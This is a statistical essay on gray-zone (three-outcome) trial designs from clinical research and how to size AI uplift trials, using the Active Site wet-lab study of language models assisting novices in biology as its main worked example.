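So 86% of trials of a borderline drug end in a firm verdict, and which one is a matter of chance. This happens because the limits on gray verdicts make the gray zone much narrower than the random error in the estimate. A "go" from such a trial therefore does not show that the drug is better than borderline.

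Storer's limits would prevent this, but the trial would need many more events. If it has to reach the right firm verdict 85% of the time under each hypothesis, and end gray at least 60% of the time for a drug midway between them, it would need about 305 events by the same normal approximation. A planner with only 64 events could widen the gray zone until 60% of trials of midway drugs ended gray, but then about 45% of trials of clearly useless or clearly good drugs would end gray too.

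Lui makes the related criticism that the gray zone should contain the effects doctors consider borderline, but in these designs its edges depend on the error rates and the sample size. Shan's table gives an example in which the drug, the disease, the two hypotheses and the 15% error rates all stay the same. The zone runs from 0.772 to 0.845 if the planner requires 75% correct firm verdicts, and from 0.752 to 0.866 if the planner requires 70%.

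Lui would define the borderline range first and give a firm verdict only if the data show that the true rate lies outside it. If the standard treatment has a response rate of 35% and anything from 32.5% to 37.5% counts as equivalent, one such design takes 77 patients. It advances the drug if at least 35 respond, stops it if at most 19 do, and leaves the decision to other considerations, such as side effects, if 20 to 34 do. This middle zone reflects the chosen borderline range, but it is so wide that a drug that merely matches the standard treatment would fall in it about 93% of the time.

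That could be acceptable if the sponsor has a specific plan for the middle range. Guo, Hui and Zhong (2023), in *Single-arm phase II three-outcome designs with handling of over-running/under-running*, describe such a plan for an unnamed cancer drug. The developers would run a phase III trial of the drug alone if the response rate was above 50%, end its development for that cancer if the rate was below 30%, and test it in combination with an existing treatment if the rate was in between.

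Lui also points out that a result can contradict both hypotheses. If 20 of 49 patients respond, a normal approximation rejects a true rate of 30% at the 5% level and a true rate of 50% at the 10% level. The exact binomial probabilities are about 7% and 13%, so neither rate is actually rejected with 49 patients, but both would be if the same proportion responded in a larger trial. This conflict arises when the sample is larger than a two-outcome design with the same error rates would need, because the error limits then put the "go" boundary below the "stop" boundary. Shan's procedure avoids the problem because it never requires more events than the two-outcome design. A planner who already has a larger sample, such as a long list of test items, can drop the gray zone and use a single threshold with lower error rates.

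### Two criteria instead of two thresholds

A dual-criterion design produces a third outcome by requiring the drug to pass two tests. If it passes only one, the verdict can be inconclusive. In the lung cancer trial that Roychoudhury and colleagues describe, "go" required both a statistically significant benefit and an estimated hazard ratio of 0.70 or better, because the developers had decided that a smaller benefit would not clearly justify continuing. If the true hazard ratio is exactly 0.70, the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below that value, so the chance of "go" is about 50% no matter how large the trial is. *BOP2-DC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a Bayesian version with the verdicts "go", "consider" and "no-go".

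Wang and colleagues combine this idea with limits on the gray zone. Their first criterion is the new treatment's lead over the comparison group, and their second is its own response rate. They limit both error rates, as well as the probability of a gray verdict under the alternative hypothesis and the average probability of a gray verdict across the two hypotheses. A computer uses exact binomial probabilities to find designs that meet these limits, then picks the one with the best score for small size and high power.

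In one design by Wang and colleagues, the response rate is 30% without the new treatment, and the planner hopes for 50% with it. Each group has 20 patients. The verdict is to stop the treatment unless its group has at least one more responder than the comparison group. If it does, the verdict is "go" when the treatment group has eight or more responders and gray when it has fewer. The standard formula for a two-outcome design with 20% error rates gives 66 patients in total, so this design's 40 is a 39% reduction. Across all 20 pairs of response rates, Wang and colleagues report reductions of 26.7% to 51.7%.

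Those savings come with many more gray verdicts than in Shan's example. In the 40-patient design, a useless treatment gets a gray verdict 24% of the time and a correct "stop" only 57% of the time. In another design, 42% of trials of a useless treatment end gray. The search also allowed power as low as 75%, below the nominal target of 80%.

The second criterion also requires knowing the comparison group's response rate in advance. If patients in both groups respond at 45% instead of 30%, eight responders out of 20 is no longer hard to reach, and the 40-patient design advances a useless treatment about 42% of the time instead of 19%. Wang and colleagues suggest sizing the trial for the worst rate within a confidence interval, but their demonstration uses a 30% confidence interval, which leaves out most of the uncertainty. An uplift trial with a novel task would be especially prone to this problem,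 since nobody may know beforehand how many volunteers can do the task without a model.

### Applying the method to a difference between two proportions

An uplift trial usually measures the share of people in each group who complete a task. Shan's procedure also works for these proportions, but the standard error differs between the two hypotheses because the random error in a proportion depends on its value.

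Let p_C be the success rate without the model, p_A the success rate with an acceptable model and p_D the success rate with a dangerous one. In a rule-in evaluation the null hypothesis is p_A, so α_a is the probability of an immediate false alarm and β_a that of an immediate false clearance. With n people per group, the estimated difference between the groups has variance V_A/n or V_D/n, where

V_A = p_C(1 − p_C) + p_A(1 − p_A)

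V_D = p_C(1 − p_C) + p_D(1 − p_D)

The upper threshold, which flags the model as dangerous, and the lower threshold, which clears it, each need their own number of people per group:

n_flag = [z(1 − α_a)√V_A + z(c₁)√V_D]² / (p_D − p_A)²

n_clear = [z(1 − β_a)√V_D + z(c₀)√V_A]² / (p_D − p_A)²

Suppose 30% of volunteers can complete a task with ordinary tools, and an acceptable model leaves this rate unchanged while a dangerous one raises it to 50%. With Shan's limits of at most a 15% chance of a wrong verdict and at least a 75% chance of a correct one, n_flag is 32 and n_clear is 33, so each group needs 33 people. A two-outcome design with 15% error rates would need 48 per group. The trial would clear the model if the success rate of the group using it was less than about 8 percentage points above the other group's, and flag it if the difference was more than about 12.

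Successes come in whole numbers, which limits where the thresholds can go. With 33 people per group, each additional success raises a group's success rate by 3 percentage points, and the gray zone contains only one result, a lead of exactly three people. Flagging the model at a lead of four gives a false alarm rate of about 17%, which exceeds the limit, and flagging it at five misses too many dangerous models. The smallest design that meets all four limits has 40 people per group. It clears the model at a lead of three or less and flags it at five or more. A two-outcome design needs about 54 per group when it also accounts for whole numbers. If the model's true effect is midway, at 40% success, the 40-person design returns a gray verdict only 9% of the time.

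Wang and colleagues describe a version closer to this recipe in the supplement to the dual-criterion paper. It uses a lower and an upper threshold for the difference, as well as a minimum success rate.

A safety team will probably want fewer false clearances than this. Lowering β_a to 5% raises n_clear to 61 but leaves n_flag at 32, so the sample is larger than the upper threshold requires. The team could use the extra people to flag about 90% of dangerous models instead of 75%, or to cut false alarms from 15% to about 4%. Shan's rule favors detecting whatever the alternative hypothesis describes. In a rule-in evaluation, that means flagging more dangerous models. In a rule-out evaluation, the alternative is that the model is acceptable, so the rule would reduce false alarms instead. A team that runs a rule-out evaluation with Shan's software should therefore override that step if it cares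 more about recognizing dangerous models.

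## What a gray-zone verdict costs when the later decision is counted

A gray-zone verdict only postpones the choice between "go" and "stop", and whoever makes that choice later can get it wrong. Sargent and Shan limit the immediate error rates, which exclude these later mistakes. Wilson and colleagues argue that a fair comparison with a two-outcome design must count them, and when it does, most or all of the saving in sample size disappears.

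### Two ways to make the same mistake

A trial can advance a useless treatment in two ways, as LICTR, the Leeds clinical trials institute behind this analysis, explains. The result may cross the "go" threshold by chance, or it may land in the gray zone and the people in charge may then decide to go ahead. If m is the probability of a wrong decision after a gray verdict, the overall error rates are

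α = α_a + mλ

β = β_a + mδ

where λ and δ are the probabilities of a gray verdict under the null and alternative hypotheses. The value of m could differ between the hypotheses, but Wilson and colleagues mostly assume that it is the same.

In the adherence pilot, where 50% adherence is too low and 70% is good enough, a Sargent design needed 42 participants instead of 53. To meet its limits with 42 participants, the pilot has to stop at 25 or fewer adherers and go ahead at 27 or more, which leaves 26 as the only gray result.

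| Rule with 42 participants | Type I error (true rate 50%) | Type II error (true rate 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Go at 26 or more | 8.2% | 9.7% |
| Go at 27 or more | 4.4% | 16.4% |
| Gray at 26, immediate errors only | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| Gray at 26, then a coin toss | 6.3% | 13.0% |

If only immediate errors are counted, each error rate equals the lower of the two rates from the single-threshold rules. But a team that observes 26 adherers still has to act. If it tosses a coin, each error rate is halfway between the rates from those two rules, and both exceed the 5% and 10% that the planner wanted.

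### Why the later decision may be no better than a coin toss

Wilson and colleagues recommend assuming that m is 0.5 unless there is a good reason to expect better. In the pilot, the number of adherers is a sufficient statistic, which means it contains all the information in the data about the adherence rate. Rereading the same 42 records after a gray verdict will therefore add nothing about that rate. In a wider gray zone, the team could decide by which end the result was nearer, but then it would be using a single threshold inside the zone.

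Dehbi and Hackshaw (2020), in *Sample size calculation in randomised phase II selection trials*, already made this assumption for trials that choose between two drugs. If the response rates are close, the investigators choose by side effects, cost or quality of life. When those factors are unrelated to which drug shrinks more tumors, the investigators will pick the more effective drug half the time.

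With m at 0.5 and overall errors limited to 5% and 10%, the smallest design that Wilson and colleagues find has 52 participants. It saves one person compared with the two-outcome design, and only because participants come in whole numbers. If the team tosses a coin at exactly 32 adherers out of 52, the error rates are 4.9% and 9.6%, and no single threshold gets both under their limits. (The paper gives the two-outcome size as 53 in some places and 52 in others. It also prints a 20% limit on type II errors for this calculation, but its sample sizes match a limit of 10%.)

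LICTR's free software package, *tout*, searches for the smallest design that meets limits on the overall error rates for the m the planner enters. In one of the institute's examples, the hypotheses are response rates of 20% and 40%, and the error limits are 10% and 20%. With m at 0.5, the package returns a 24-patient trial whose two thresholds coincide, so it has no gray zone.

### Shan's 64 events

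The same accounting applies to Shan's cancer trial, which needed 64 events with a gray zone and 93 without one. The overall error rates below are calculated from Shan's thresholds, not taken from the paper.

A trial with 64 events and a single threshold midway between the hypotheses, at a hazard ratio of about 0.81, has an error rate of 19.5% in each direction. With Shan's two thresholds, 15% of trials end in a wrong firm verdict and another 10% end in the gray zone. If a coin toss decides the gray-zone trials, half of those verdicts are wrong, and the overall error rate is 20%. This is slightly worse than with the single threshold because the coin toss doesn't depend on which side of 0.81 the estimate fell.

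| Chance of a wrong decision after a gray verdict (m) | Overall error rate with 64 events | Events a two-outcome design needs for that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 93 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 79 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 73 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 62 |

So the three-outcome trial, with 64 events, matches the 93-event trial only if nobody decides a gray result wrongly. It contains less information about the drug, and labeling some of its results gray does not add any.

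### A default action turns three outcomes back into two

A team may prefer to decide in advance how it will respond to a gray verdict. Suppose an uplift trial has the same operating figures as Shan's design, with acceptable uplift as the null hypothesis and dangerous uplift as the alternative. Under either hypothesis, 75% of trials end in the right firm verdict, 15% in the wrong firm verdict and 10% in a gray verdict.

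| Response to a gray verdict | False clearance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Always apply safeguards | 15% | 25% |
| Always release without them | 25% | 15% |
| Toss a coin | 20% | 20% |

If the team always applies safeguards after a gray-zone verdict, every result above the lower threshold leads to safeguards, and the design has only two outcomes, separated by a single, cautious threshold. If the team always releases the model instead, only the upper threshold matters. Either policy may be sensible, depending on how harmful each error would be, but the team could have had the same error rates by choosing one threshold at the start.

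The effect is similar if the team follows a less rigid habit and applies safeguards after a fraction q of gray verdicts, regardless of whether the model is dangerous. Then m is q for an acceptable model and 1 − q for a dangerous one. These add up to 1, so changing q moves errors from one column of the table to the other while their total stays at 40%. Wilson and colleagues tried such a bias, in favor of going ahead after a gray result, and found that it had little effect on the best design for their pilot. To reduce the total, the team needs information that differs between dangerous and acceptable models.

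### When later evidence helps

Wilson and colleagues suggest that a second measurement in the same trial could supply some of that information. If participants who adhere to a treatment also tend to stay in the study, a high retention rate would be evidence that the true adherence rate is higher than the estimate. How much this helps depends on how strongly adherence and retention are correlated, which planners may not know in advance.

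The benefit is modest unless the later decision is quite reliable. If m is 0.2, the adherence pilot needs 41 participants instead of 52, about 20% fewer. That design has a gray zone from 24 to 27 adherers, and if the true rate is 70%, the pilot ends there 29% of the time. If the planner assumes m is 0.2 and it is really 0.5, the overall error rates are 9.4% and 18.8%, nearly double the intended 5% and 10%. The same 41 participants with one threshold at 26 would give 5.9% and 13.8%, so a team that overrates its own judgment can do worse on both errors than a team that plans no gray zone.

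Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead investigators how likely their newly registered trial was to reach statistical significance on its main outcome. In the 104 trials with known results, the average forecast was 60%, but only 43% reached it. By a standard measure of accuracy, the forecasts were no better than answering 50% every time.

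But the investigators had some ability to tell good prospects from bad ones. When a successful trial was paired with a failed one, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 76% of the time. If the forecasts in each group are roughly normally distributed, someone who corrected for the investigators' optimism and chose the best cutoff would be wrong about 31% of the time. This is only a rough guide to m, because the investigators made their forecasts before the trials and only 17% of those invited took part. It suggests that m could be below 0.5 if someone adjusts for the investigators' optimism, but probably not if the investigators decide for themselves.

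### How wide the gray zone should be

The quality of the later evidence also determines how wide the gray zone should be. A similar problem arises in machine learning when a classifier may decline to label a difficult case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard solution, Chow's rule. If a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and declining incurs a loss of c, the classifier should decline whenever its best guess has a probability of at least c of being wrong. With two possible labels, that probability is never more than 0.5, so the classifier should never decline if c is above 0.5.

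Declining to give a verdict in a trial carries an expected loss of at least m, the chance that the later decision is wrong, and any delay or extra work adds to it. Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely, the two errors are equally bad and delay adds no loss. At the edges of Shan's gray zone, a best guess from the trial alone would then be wrong about 42% of the time. The zone is therefore the right width for a team whose later decisions are also wrong about 42% of the time, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

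A team with an m of 0.2 should use a much wider zone, from a hazard ratio of about 0.66 to 0.99. With 64 events, its overall error rate would be about 13%, which a two-outcome design would need 106 events to match. But 43% of trials would end gray under either hypothesis, so that error rate would depend heavily on the later evidence being as good as the team believed. The team could also use such evidence in every trial, but with a gray zone it needs to collect the evidence only when the trial's own result is unclear.

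Drug developers have made this trade. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022) describes a phase II cancer trial with a "consider" zone, designed so that at most 30% of trials would end in it. The zone made the trial considerably smaller than a two-outcome one, but the paper notes that it also raised the risk of a wrong final conclusion, even after the team had reviewed additional data.

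The additional information also has to be relevant to the question. *Implementation and pratical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (2022) lists preclinical data, clinical experience, information from patient organizations and knowledge of competing drugs among what a team might consider after an unclear result. Knowledge of competing drugs may help a company decide whether a drug is worth developing, but it isn't evidence about whether the drug works, so it cannot lower m.

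AI evaluators could have the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of whether language models help novices with five hands-on laboratory tasks. If a trial like this ended in the gray zone, evaluators might turn to computer-based results like those in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That would help only if models that are dangerous in the laboratory raise these scores more than models that are not. If both kinds of model raise them equally, m is still 0.5 despite the extra data.

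### Paying for a gray zone that catches borderline cases

Limiting the overall error rates does not ensure that trials of borderline treatments end in the gray zone. A planner who wants them to end there also needs Storer's limit on firm verdicts at the midpoint between the hypotheses.

For the adherence pilot, Wilson and colleagues allow a firm verdict at most 40% of the time if the true rate is 60%. With m at 0.5 and the same limits on overall errors, the pilot then needs 98 participants instead of 52, because half of the gray verdicts under each hypothesis will end in the wrong decision.

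If the sample size is fixed, adding a gray zone raises the error rates. Wilson and colleagues compare two rules for a trial with 30 participants. Going ahead if at least 18 adhere gives error rates of 18% and 8%. With a gray zone from 16 to 20 adherers, a treatment with 60% adherence gets a gray verdict 65% of the time, but the overall error rates rise to 22% and 21%.

Better decisions after a gray verdict reduce the extra sample size but don't necessarily eliminate it. CRAN's software guide, *Three-outcome clinical trial design (tout)*, gives an example of a pilot that limits overall errors to 5% and 20% and allows a firm verdict at most half the time at the midpoint. The pilot needs 66 participants if m, the probability of a wrong decision after a gray verdict, is 0.5. It needs 46 if m is 0.3 under the null hypothesis and 0.4 under the alternative. A design with a single threshold meets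 the same error limits with 37 participants.

### Fixing the problem after a gray verdict

A gray zone can require even more participants if planners want to use it to fix a problem before going ahead. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the pilot would need 275 participants instead of 52 if planners knew that a change to the treatment would raise adherence by 12.5 percentage points.

The increase is so large because the planned fix changes which treatments are worth keeping. A treatment with 57.5% adherence would reach 70% after the fix, so the pilot may wrongly abandon it at most 10% of the time. With m at 0.5, half of gray verdicts still end in abandonment, so at most 20% of pilots of this treatment can end gray and at least 80% must end in an immediate "go". But if the true rate is 50%, an immediate "go" may happen only 5% of the time. The pilot therefore has to distinguish 57.5% from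 50%, which takes about 275 people.

Most of the extra participants are needed because of the coin toss. If the team instead committed to making the fix and going ahead after every gray verdict, fewer than 60 participants would be enough. The lower threshold would only have to distinguish treatments at 57.5%, which the fix could raise to 70%, from treatments at 37.5%, which it could raise only to 50%. A default action can therefore be valuable when it changes what the trial measured. For an AI developer, adding safeguards by default could work this way if the safeguards reliably made a dangerous model acceptable.

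Teams seldom know the effect of a fix so precisely. If it is exactly 5 percentage points, the pilot needs 71 participants, but if it could be anywhere from 0 to 5, the pilot needs 93. Widening a known effect of 10 points to a range of 10 to 15 raises the requirement from 158 to 620. These figures all assume an m of 0.5. Wilson and colleagues point out that teams run many pilots to find unforeseen problems, whose fixes nobody can specify beforehand. They suggest that a team with an unexpected fix may need a second pilot to check that it works. A developer that adds new safeguards after a gray verdict would similarly need to test them.

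### Why planners might still want a third outcome

The comparison so far assumes that people follow the verdict of a two-outcome trial, which Sargent and colleagues doubted. Haslam, Olivier and Prasad (2023), in *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials*, found some support for that doubt in 186 published trials. Of the 119 trials that missed their main endpoint, 46 still had a positive conclusion. None of the 62 that met their main endpoint had a negative conclusion.

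Publishing a positive conclusion is different from deciding to run another trial. But if sponsors overruled "stop" verdicts that often, regardless of whether the drug worked, the type I error rate would be about 45% instead of the planned 10%. A gray zone could limit this by allowing discretion only over borderline results. With Shan's limits, a sponsor that went ahead after every gray verdict but obeyed the firm ones would advance 25% of useless drugs. The data of Haslam and colleagues don't show that sponsors would obey firm verdicts. All five trials with equivocal results also had positive conclusions, which suggests that an unclear result may work as a "go" in practice.

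Shan defends the design as a way to make planners think about unclear results in advance, which some trials do poorly. Dehbi and Hackshaw describe a leukemia trial whose protocol called the result "statistically ambiguous" if the two groups were fewer than three responses apart. The investigators would then choose a treatment schedule using other criteria, which the protocol did not specify. This trial and two similar ones also calculated their sample sizes without allowing for the range of ambiguous results. A planner who follows Shan would at least know the probability of a gray verdict, and could also state a value of m to get the overall error rates.

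The most compelling of Sargent's arguments, according to LICTR, is that the main outcome should not always settle the decision, because other effects of a treatment matter too. The formula for overall errors counts it as a mistake to continue with any drug whose response rate is at the null value, even if it has far milder side effects than the alternatives. When two treatments are about equally effective, choosing the less toxic one is reasonable even though it provides no new evidence about effectiveness.

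This flexibility can require only a slightly larger sample if the gray zone is narrow. Dehbi and Hackshaw consider a trial that should pick the better of two drugs 80% of the time when their response rates are 40% and 50%. If the investigators always choose the drug with more responses, they need 36 patients per group. If they can choose on other grounds whenever the observed rates are within 5 percentage points, they need 38. An AI developer could use the same approach when a model's uplift is borderline, and decide whether to add safeguards based on their cost.

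## Sizing a trial of whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks

Uplift trials, like randomized phase II trials, are usually small because each participant is expensive. The largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory ended without a clear answer, although its planners had calculated a sample size that should have given one.

### The Active Site trial

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, which ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the laboratory work of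 making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), compared with 4 of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). The risk ratio (the rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. There is no sign in these data that AI helped, but they are also compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

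Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They wanted 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per group. The standard formula for comparing two proportions reproduces this:

n = [z(1 − α)√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z(power)√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected rates and p̄ is their average, 29.6%. The calculation is (1.645 × 0.646 + 1.282 × 0.627)² / 0.216² = 74.6.

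The earlier n_flag formula for three-outcome uplift trials gives only 63, because it fixes the threshold in advance from an assumed success rate without AI. If the assumed rate is too low, the false alarm rate will be higher than planned. The standard test estimates the success rate without AI from the trial's own data, which takes more people but keeps the false alarm rate close to 5% even when the planners' guess is wrong. The standard test is the better choice when a team is unsure of that success rate.

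### The wrong baseline

The planners guessed badly. They calculated the 18.8% from an assumed success rate for each core task, and they also assumed that people who succeeded at one task would be more likely to succeed at another.

| Task | Without AI: assumed | Without AI: actual | With AI: assumed | With AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
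| Producing virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumed success rate without AI was about right for the first task but more than three times too high for the other two. These errors multiply across a chain of tasks. If success at each task had been independent, only about 1% of the internet group would have finished all three. The actual share was higher because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks.

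Experts also overestimated the novices. In Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 people forecast the result before they knew it. They were biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, though the groups were small. Each group's guess about the success rate without AI would have led to a very different trial:

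| Success rate without AI | Whose figure | People per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Median virologist | 33 |
| 18.8% | The trial's planners | 70 |
| 12% | Median of all forecasters | 126 |
| 8% | Median superforecaster | 203 |
| 6.6% | Actual result | 253 |

These sizes give 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. When success is rare, halving the baseline success rate roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect the same ratio. The last figure rises to about 280 with Fisher's exact test. Hong and colleagues switched to that test because there were so few successes, and they did so before they knew who was in which group.

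A trial with 253 people per group would be more than three times as large as this one, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post by one of the trial's organizers (METR, 2026). At the same cost per participant, the larger trial would cost about $6.3 million, though METR says that most of the costs are fixed.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, at the observed baseline success rate of 6.6%, their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so these ratios would raise the success rate to about 12% and 17%. The calculation used the observed baseline but not the observed effect, so it avoids the usual problem with post-hoc power and shows what the trial could have missed.

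### Two thresholds for the same data

The trial had one threshold, for showing that AI helped. A three-outcome version would also need a threshold for clearing the models of dangerous uplift. Suppose the planners had allowed a 5% chance of each wrong firm verdict and defined dangerous uplift as the 21.6-point difference in their plan. With 75 people per group, both thresholds would have been at a difference of about 10 percentage points, leaving almost no range of inconclusive results. The actual difference was −1.4 points, so the trial would have cleared the models easily.

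That verdict would be misleading if a doubling is dangerous. The planners chose 21.6 points when they thought that increase was roughly a doubling, but from the actual baseline of 6.6% it is more than a quadrupling. A doubling would add only 6.6 points, and a trial with these thresholds would have about a three-in-four chance of clearing a model that caused one.

If the definition of danger is a doubling, whatever the baseline, the thresholds move. Given the five successes in the internet group, they would be:

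| 0 to 3 successes with AI | 4 to 12 successes with AI | 13 or more successes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Gray zone | Flag |

The AI group had four successes, which puts the result in the gray zone, one success too many for clearance. The lower threshold comes from the same approximate method that the trial used for its risk ratio intervals. A stricter exact test would also have left the result in the gray zone.

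A gray verdict about a doubling can still be a firm verdict about larger effects. The upper ends of the trial's 95% intervals are 6.9 percentage points and a ratio of 2.62, which settle several possible definitions of danger:

| Definition of dangerous uplift | Does the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|
| 21.6 points more, as in the plan | Yes |
| 15 points more, METR's example of a larger uplift | Yes |
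| Five times the success rate, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' example | Yes |
| Three times the success rate | Yes |
| Twice the success rate | No |

Whether the trial was too small therefore depends on which of these matters. Parry and colleagues provide some evidence. They asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, and the median forecast for the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters thus judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the outbreak risk, and the 2025 trial was large enough to rule out an uplift of that size for the models and novices it tested. But these forecasts are opinions about a rare event, and someone who considers a smaller increase in risk unacceptable would need a larger trial.

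Ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes even more people than detecting one, because the test compares the AI group's rate with twice the internet group's rate, and doubling that rate also doubles its random error. If AI has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed in both groups, a trial needs about 380 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling at the 5% level.

### Pooling the tasks afterwards

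Because so few people finished all three tasks, Hong and colleagues also used the rest of their data, fitting a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, according to the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

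This is useful evidence, but it cannot replace the planned analysis. The researchers turned to it after seeing that the main outcome was uninformative, and they picked this model from four candidates by how well each predicted held-out data. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring. But nobody had decided beforehand what result would count as danger or safety, so the analysis's rates of false alarms and false clearances are unknown. An attacker also has to complete every step, whereas the analysis estimates an average over tasks, which can rise because of the easy ones.

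Suppose the researchers had planned this analysis, with a rule to flag the models if the probability of any benefit exceeded 95% and to clear them if the probability of a doubling fell below 5%. The trial would still have ended without a clear verdict. The first probability was 85.5%, and the second was roughly 13% if the uncertainty about the ratio is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. A future trial could register such a rule in advance and use simulations to estimate its error rates.

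### Counting partial progress

Choosing an outcome that more people reach is a better way to use the unfinished work. The trial had an intermediate milestone for each of the four tasks after the introductory one. About 24% of the internet group reached the milestone for assembling DNA, and a trial needs only about 50 people per group to detect a doubling from that baseline. The observed ratio was 1.21, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.06, narrower than the one for the main outcome. An outcome can also be too easy. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, so no model could have doubled that rate.

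Uplift trials could also measure time to completion, with each participant who finishes counting as an event in Shan's time-to-event design. Shan's table lists 25 events for a hazard ratio of 0.50, and the same number would be enough for a ratio of 2. The trial had only nine completions of the full sequence, but 95 people succeeded in growing cells, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02).

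The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be, because the same people took part in all the steps and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the early ones. When the researchers modeled how far each participant got, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the pattern as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

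A later reanalysis of the same trial shows that partial outcomes need careful checking. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Under the original scoring, 56 people in the AI group passed the step of choosing materials. But many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method. Twelve people eventually succeeded at that task, so the success rate in the hands-on part was 41% of the 29 who had a chance, not 21% of the original 56. This also means that bad advice from the models explained more of the failures than the original scoring suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

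Planners also have to show that the partial outcome predicts the dangerous one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on computer-based problems, using models from roughly the same period as the laboratory trial. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87), so even this small study established more than a doubling. The effect was large, and ten participants answered questions both with and without AI, which removes much of the noise from differences in ability. But the laboratory trial ruled out an effect of that size on finishing the core tasks, so a clear result on an outcome that is easier to measure may not show whether AI helps people do the dangerous task.

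### How large a pilot has to be

Hong and colleagues suggest that future planners may need larger pilot studies to find a realistic baseline. A small pilot helps little when success is rare. If the true success rate is 6.6%, half of ten-person pilots will have no successes, and about one in seven will have at least two, suggesting a rate of 20% or more. A pilot would need about 50 people, two-thirds the size of one group in the trial itself, to distinguish a true rate of 6.6% from the planned 18.8% with 80% power and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the planned rate.

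The internet group in the Active Site trial can serve as a pilot for the next trial, but its five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.8% to 14.5%. Detecting a doubling takes about 630 people per group if the true rate is 2.8% and about 100 if it is 14.5%. Planners could choose a size near the larger number, or pick an outcome whose baseline can be estimated more precisely. They should at least calculate the power at several plausible baselines, because the single figure of 90% power didn't show how much depended on one guess about the baseline.

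Power falls further when participants drop out or when people in the comparison group use AI. In the trial, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. When dropouts are counted this way, losing one person in six from each group shrinks the difference between the groups by about a sixth. Four people in the internet group also admitted to occasional AI use. Removing them did not change the conclusions, but a trial can miss a real effect if a larger share of the comparison group secretly uses AI.

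METR proposes running a large trial perhaps twice a year, rather than one for every release, because four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Testing several models together would also require fewer participants. With 253 people per group, three separate trials would need about 1,500 people, while one trial comparing three models with the same internet-only group would need about 1,000. However, an unusually weak or strong internet-only group would distort all three comparisons. METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, since a model may be in use for months before the next trial.

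### Description, or a stricter test

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, attempted a three-day genetic engineering task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five with only the internet. With groups of five, a lead must be at least four people to be significant in a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level.

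Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis testing to make sense. They would rather record in detail what goes wrong and where. In preliminary sessions, for example, volunteers using an earlier AI system kept getting instructions to press a red button that did not exist. Observations like this can help researchers design safeguards, and could help planners choose better outcome measures. They also recommend splitting the procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one, so every participant provides data on every step.

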